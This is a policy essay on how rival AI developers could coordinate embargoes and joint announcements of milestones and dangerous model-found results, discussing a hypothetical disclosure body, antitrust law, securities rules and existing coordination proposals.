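Some milestones, such as a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad, are clear, but others are not. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic describes a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". No one could easily name the day a company first had such a system. AI already does a growing share of the research, people will probably go on approving budgets and buying chips, and each company could draw the line where it suited its own model. Particle physicists had agreed on 5 sigma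 as the threshold for a discovery before anyone found the Higgs boson. AI developers would also need to agree on a test in advance, but they might then train their models to pass it.

The main objection to sharing a milestone is that first place brings customers, capital, staff and a lead in further research, which a joint announcement does not divide. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the company's attempt to lead partly on these grounds. He thinks a leading company can do more to pull its rivals towards safer practices, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Half of the headlines is also a small incentive for a company that expects large commercial gains. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race while it prepared to sell shares and spoke of a potential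 market worth $30 trillion.

Publicity still affects when companies act. According to *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, when OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, Altman told employees to fast-track a competing product. The company released ChatGPT two weeks later. In 2026 the companies raced to sell shares, each hoping to shape how investors valued them both. Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had filed confidentially, and OpenAI followed a week later.

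These episodes are good evidence that each company moves its dates because of the other, but weaker evidence that announcing at the same time would help. The main benefit of releasing ChatGPT was the users it attracted, and a joint announcement would not have given Anthropic half of them.

A company that announces a month later keeps its research lead, because its own staff can use the model in the meantime. But it loses a month of sales and investors' attention, and risks a rival taking both. Suppose launching a month before a rival is worth $500 million, of which $50 million comes from headlines alone. If the companies announce together but each sells its model whenever it likes, the agreement removes a tenth of the incentive to hurry. Agreeing to start selling on the same date as well would remove nearly all of it, but an agreement between competitors about when to sell is much harder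 to defend in court.

Like any late tie, even that stronger version would calm the race only in its last few weeks, when final safety tests happen. The wait also has a downside if the public and the government don't know that such a model exists. Any agreement about milestones should therefore require the companies to tell the government about the model straight away.

### From day 0 to release

Suppose Lyon and Osaka are now rival AI developers, and both have signed a standing agreement with a trusted body. The body might resemble CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities. It would have cryptographers on staff and would not be run by a code-breaking agency.

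On day 0 Lyon's unreleased model finds an attack on a signature method that banks use. Lyon sends the body a sealed report that names the method, the key lengths affected and the computing power required. It keeps the attack itself on its own computers and sends the body only a hash of the file, so it can later prove what it had. The body records the date. Anyone who stole the report would learn what was weak but not how to exploit it, though knowing the weak point would still be a useful clue.

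By day 3 the body has tested the claim with fresh keys, and it tells the maintainers of the banks' software what to replace. They estimate that the most important systems need 120 days. The embargo binds Lyon from the moment Lyon reports, whether or not a rival exists. If the embargo applied only to matched results, Lyon might take the body's silence as a sign that it had no rival and announce at once.

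Osaka reports an attack on day 20 and passes the same test. Two people at the body now compare the reports. Software can't do this by comparing hashes, because two descriptions of the same attack produce different hashes. The two people can answer "same", "overlapping" or "unrelated". Nobody made such a comparison before OpenAI offered Buckmaster and Alpöge credit for a theorem they had not proved.

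The reports match, so on day 22 the body tells each company who the other is, but nothing about the other's method. The companies have little left to negotiate because both accepted the rules before either had a result, so Lyon can't use its twenty-day lead to demand better terms. Until day 120, neither may publish the attack or hint at it, for instance by boasting of a breakthrough in cryptography. Both may keep selling and improving their models.

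The agreement also needs rules for a leak. If a newspaper reports that something is wrong with an unnamed method, the body issues a prepared statement and keeps to the agreed date. If the method's name gets out, the body publishes its advice on what to replace, because attackers now know which method is weak and small banks should know too. If the attack itself leaks, or somebody uses it, the embargo ends that day and the body names both finders.

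On day 70 a third developer, in Nairobi, reports the same attack. If its records show that it worked independently, the developer becomes a co-discoverer, and the announcement date stays the same. If Nairobi had never heard of the agreement and had published on its own, the body would release the dates of the two earlier reports within hours. Nairobi would still deserve credit for an independent discovery, and Lyon and Osaka would keep their claim to the discovery, although their announcement would no longer be a surprise.

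On day 120, the companies publish a joint announcement that lists them in alphabetical order, with what each found and when each reported it. An independent cryptographer who has seen the evidence publishes a separate comment. The attack itself stays secret until enough of the remaining systems have changed.

Printing the dates gives Lyon slightly more credit than Osaka, so the tie is not perfect. Hiding the dates, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in December, would have been worse, because Lyon would have had less reason to report promptly.

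To check a milestone, the body would test both models on tasks that neither company had seen. It would keep each company's scores from the other until both had finished, as CERN's information barrier did for the Higgs teams, and set a date for the joint announcement, perhaps 30 days away. But if Lyon released its model on day 10, customers would discover within hours what it could do, and the announcement on day 30 would no longer be news.

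A fixed calendar might work better. An evaluator could test every willing company's models and publish all the results four times a year, regardless of who was ahead. Each company would agree separately to let the evaluator publish, and none would promise to hold back a product. A company could still boast between publication dates, but reporters would have a reason to wait for the comparison.

### An outsider close behind

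If a developer outside the agreement has a 1 per cent chance each day of finding the same result, the chance that the result stays secret for n days is 0.99^n. With two such outsiders, it is 0.99^(2n).

| Length of embargo | Chance the secret survives one outsider | Chance it survives two |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 74% | 55% |
| 60 days | 55% | 30% |
| 120 days | 30% | 9% |
| 180 days | 16% | 3% |

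The constant daily chance of 1 per cent is only an illustration. A real developer may have almost no chance until its next model is ready and a high chance afterwards. If a foreign developer is 90 days behind Lyon, its model might find the attack on day 90, when the banks would still need 30 more days.

Open-weight developers pose a further problem because they publish their models' weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can then run the model and often remove its safeguards. The body would face thousands of possible finders whom it could neither invite nor punish.

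Inviting the foreign developer into the agreement on day 1 would reveal that there was something to find, and if the discovery concerned encryption, it might also alert the developer's government. An invitation a year earlier would have revealed nothing, but rival governments would have to trust the same body with their companies' most sensitive discoveries. Without that trust, the body has to consider how soon an outside developer could make the same discovery, as well as how long the slowest bank needs to prepare. It might replace the most exposed systems by day 60 and publish its advice by day 90, even if some banks were not ready.

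David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued in August that a regulator for AI would "handicap the U.S. relative to China", which would not accept the same limits (Fortune, 2026). This objection is weak against an embargo on a dangerous result, since publishing an attack sooner would not protect anyone from a Chinese developer that was about to find it. It is stronger against an agreement about milestones, because a foreign company may announce first while Lyon and Osaka wait 90 days for each other. An embargo on a milestone should therefore probably last weeks rather than months.

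### Buist v. Anthropic

Competition law became a practical problem in September 2026. On 12 September, four days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on companies to improve their models more slowly. He called some of the necessary coordination "legally challenging" and said it would need government support. He wanted a narrow antitrust waiver, a promise that the government would not treat certain safety conversations between competitors as illegal.

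Altman supported the call to slow down, but said two days later that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Lehane did not expect to need a waiver, because airlines may already share sensitive information for safety. If "several weeks" is accurate, OpenAI was probably discussing safety with Anthropic while racing to solve a problem it believed an Anthropic mathematician had solved.

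On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California (Buist v. Anthropic PBC). The plaintiffs say the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. They want triple damages and an order to stop the conduct.

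According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" and contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's support as the acceptance. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and OpenAI's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation.

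The case was still at the complaint stage on 3 October, and no court had certified a class, which would let the four plaintiffs sue on behalf of other subscribers (Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). They may struggle to prove that public statements of support amount to an agreement. It would also be difficult to show what a subscription would have been worth if the models had improved faster. Even a weak case can make lawyers cautious about talking to rivals.

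### Agreeing on a date and agreeing to slow down

American courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They condemn a few kinds, called illegal per se, without hearing any justification. Agreements to restrict output, meaning how much competitors make or sell, are among the clearest examples. Felstead, a competition lawyer, argues that a formal agreement to pause AI development could fall into this group. The features that would make the agreement work, such as firm commitments, checks and penalties, are also what a plaintiff would use to prove it existed.

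Felstead compares several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses work on it and other companies pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low, but there is little reason to expect a pause. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, the scheme is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

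Agreeing when to disclose an attack on encryption, by contrast, takes no product off the market and sets no price, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason and could see why the companies waited. Competitors have long coordinated the disclosure of computer security flaws, including the chip makers that kept Meltdown and Spectre secret together. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not break competition law.

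Safety is a less useful defence if the agreement does limit competition. Felstead cites a 1978 Supreme Court case in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

An agreement about milestones could break antitrust law even if every product stayed on sale. In 1998 the record companies PolyGram and Warner were about to sell a new Three Tenors album together. Each owned one of the group's earlier albums, and they agreed not to discount or advertise those albums for some weeks around the release. The FTC ruled this illegal, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2005. An agreement between AI companies not to publicise a new model's abilities before a certain date would be somewhat similar. Unlike the record companies, they could say they were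 using the time for safety tests, but they would have to persuade a court.

Involving officials may not help either. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court held that informal government approval was no defence to price-fixing. AI companies would probably be safer legally if each stopped cryptographic research at the NSA's request than if they promised each other to stop, since section 1 requires an agreement between companies.

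Congress could remove much of the uncertainty. In July Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill to exempt some cooperation on AI security from antitrust law. Senators tried to attach an exemption to a defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption. The administration later dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

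Companies may not need a broad antitrust exemption to share a disclosure date. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In March, Felstead proposed in Lawfare that the antitrust agencies state publicly that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Guidance that specifically covered embargoes on dangerous results would be narrower still, and much easier for the agencies to give than permission to slow down.

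### Companies that are selling shares

An embargo can also conflict with a company's duties to its investors. American companies don't have to announce every important discovery immediately, but when a company sells shares to the public, buyers can sue if an omission makes its offering documents misleading. If Lyon had praised the security of a payment service that relied on the broken signature method in its prospectus, it would have to either postpone the sale or have its lawyers change the wording without revealing the secret.

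A US rule on reporting cyberattacks is a partial model for such cases. Since 2023, it has required listed companies to report a serious attack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. They may delay if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The rule covers attacks on the company, not attacks its models have discovered, but regulators could write a similar exception for an embargo. Without one, two companies that sell shares on different dates might have to disclose on different dates.

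The law also restricts publicity that might raise demand for shares before an offering. Companies can keep publishing ordinary factual news, so a dry technical statement is fairly safe. A joint press event about a historic milestone, held a week before one of the companies sold shares, would be much harder to defend. Fortune dates Anthropic's public filing to 26 October 2026, the same day that Anthropic and OpenAI published their refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The refutations could pass as ordinary research news, but the coincidence shows how easily the timing of research announcements and share offerings can overlap.

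Once the companies have listed their shares, employees who know about an embargoed result must not trade on it. This restriction may also cover the rival's shares, because the body has told them that the rival has the result too. The body's staff would need the same rule. Some banks that advise both OpenAI and Anthropic already have internal barriers to keep one company's plans from the team working for the other.

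### Proposals that already exist

Several existing proposals contain parts of this procedure. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), by Joe O'Brien and colleagues, proposed a clearinghouse for reports of AI abilities that could do both good and harm. Developers and outside researchers would report to a coordinator, which would pass the important reports to government agencies and companies able to prepare a defence. At the time, an executive order required some reporting to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Because the clearinghouse was meant as an early-warning system, it did not need to compare rivals' reports or divide credit between them, but a coordinator that already received the reports could do both.

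Developers could also start with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, so they already have a channel for a warning such as "do not publish this yet". But the large developers run the Forum, so a small company might hesitate to let it decide who had discovered what.

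OpenAI's 2018 charter promises something more drastic than a joint announcement. It says that if a safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. It suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. If the promise were credible, a rival close to the goal would have less reason to hurry. But the charter names no broker. OpenAI would decide whether the rival shared its values and how close it was, and the rival would have to reveal its progress to a competitor to find out. If the two companies combined their work, competition authorities would want to examine that too.

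Amodei's November 2026 plan addresses the lead in further research, an advantage that a shared announcement would not remove. He proposes laws on risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how quickly AI can improve itself, and the pace of the field as a whole. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Under such a rule, a company would gain less from being a few weeks ahead, whatever it announced. A legal requirement would also largely solve the antitrust problem because, as Felstead notes, obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

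The evaluators might also make good brokers. Amodei wants them to have much the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. An organisation with staff at both Lyon and Osaka could see that the companies were equally far along without either having to ask the other. It would need a strict rule against passing on anything else, and both companies would have to be sure that its fees did not depend on pleasing one of them.

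On 29 September six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A voluntary accord like this could include a promise to use the same disclosure procedure, but it could not penalise a company that broke that promise.

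### Who else gains from a joint announcement

When a company warns that its model has a dangerous ability, it also advertises the model. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) describes two weeks in which both companies warned that AI was advancing too fast for regulators, released their most powerful models yet and filed to go public. The warnings may have been sincere, but a joint statement is more impressive than two separate ones, and it presents the companies that sign it as the ones that matter. This is a good reason to keep model names, benchmark scores and executives out of an announcement about a dangerous result.

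Smaller developers have more to fear from the rules than from the publicity. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, called the large companies' plans for coordination "a cartel by another name". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) likewise treats the request for an exemption as a ruse. Anthropic replies, in a post archived by The Code, that it tries to favour smaller rivals. It cites a Californian law that exempts companies below $500 million, and says that pacing would slow only the very best models.

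That answers the complaint about regulation better than the complaint about a closed club. Exempting a small company from a safety rule doesn't give it a share of the credit or an early warning that its encryption is weak. The body in the procedure should accept reports free of charge from anyone who can pass its test, including a university team or one person with a subscription. It should also warn companies in order of how many people they can protect, which the chip makers failed to do in 2017.

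Independent critics could lose the most from a joint announcement. Rivals may also stop criticizing each other, as some did during the genome truce. An agreement between AI developers should cover the date and the dangerous details, and leave each company free to dispute the other's evidence after the announcement. Outside cryptographers who see the evidence early should be free to do the same. If disagreeing meant losing access to future findings, the public would learn little from their approval.
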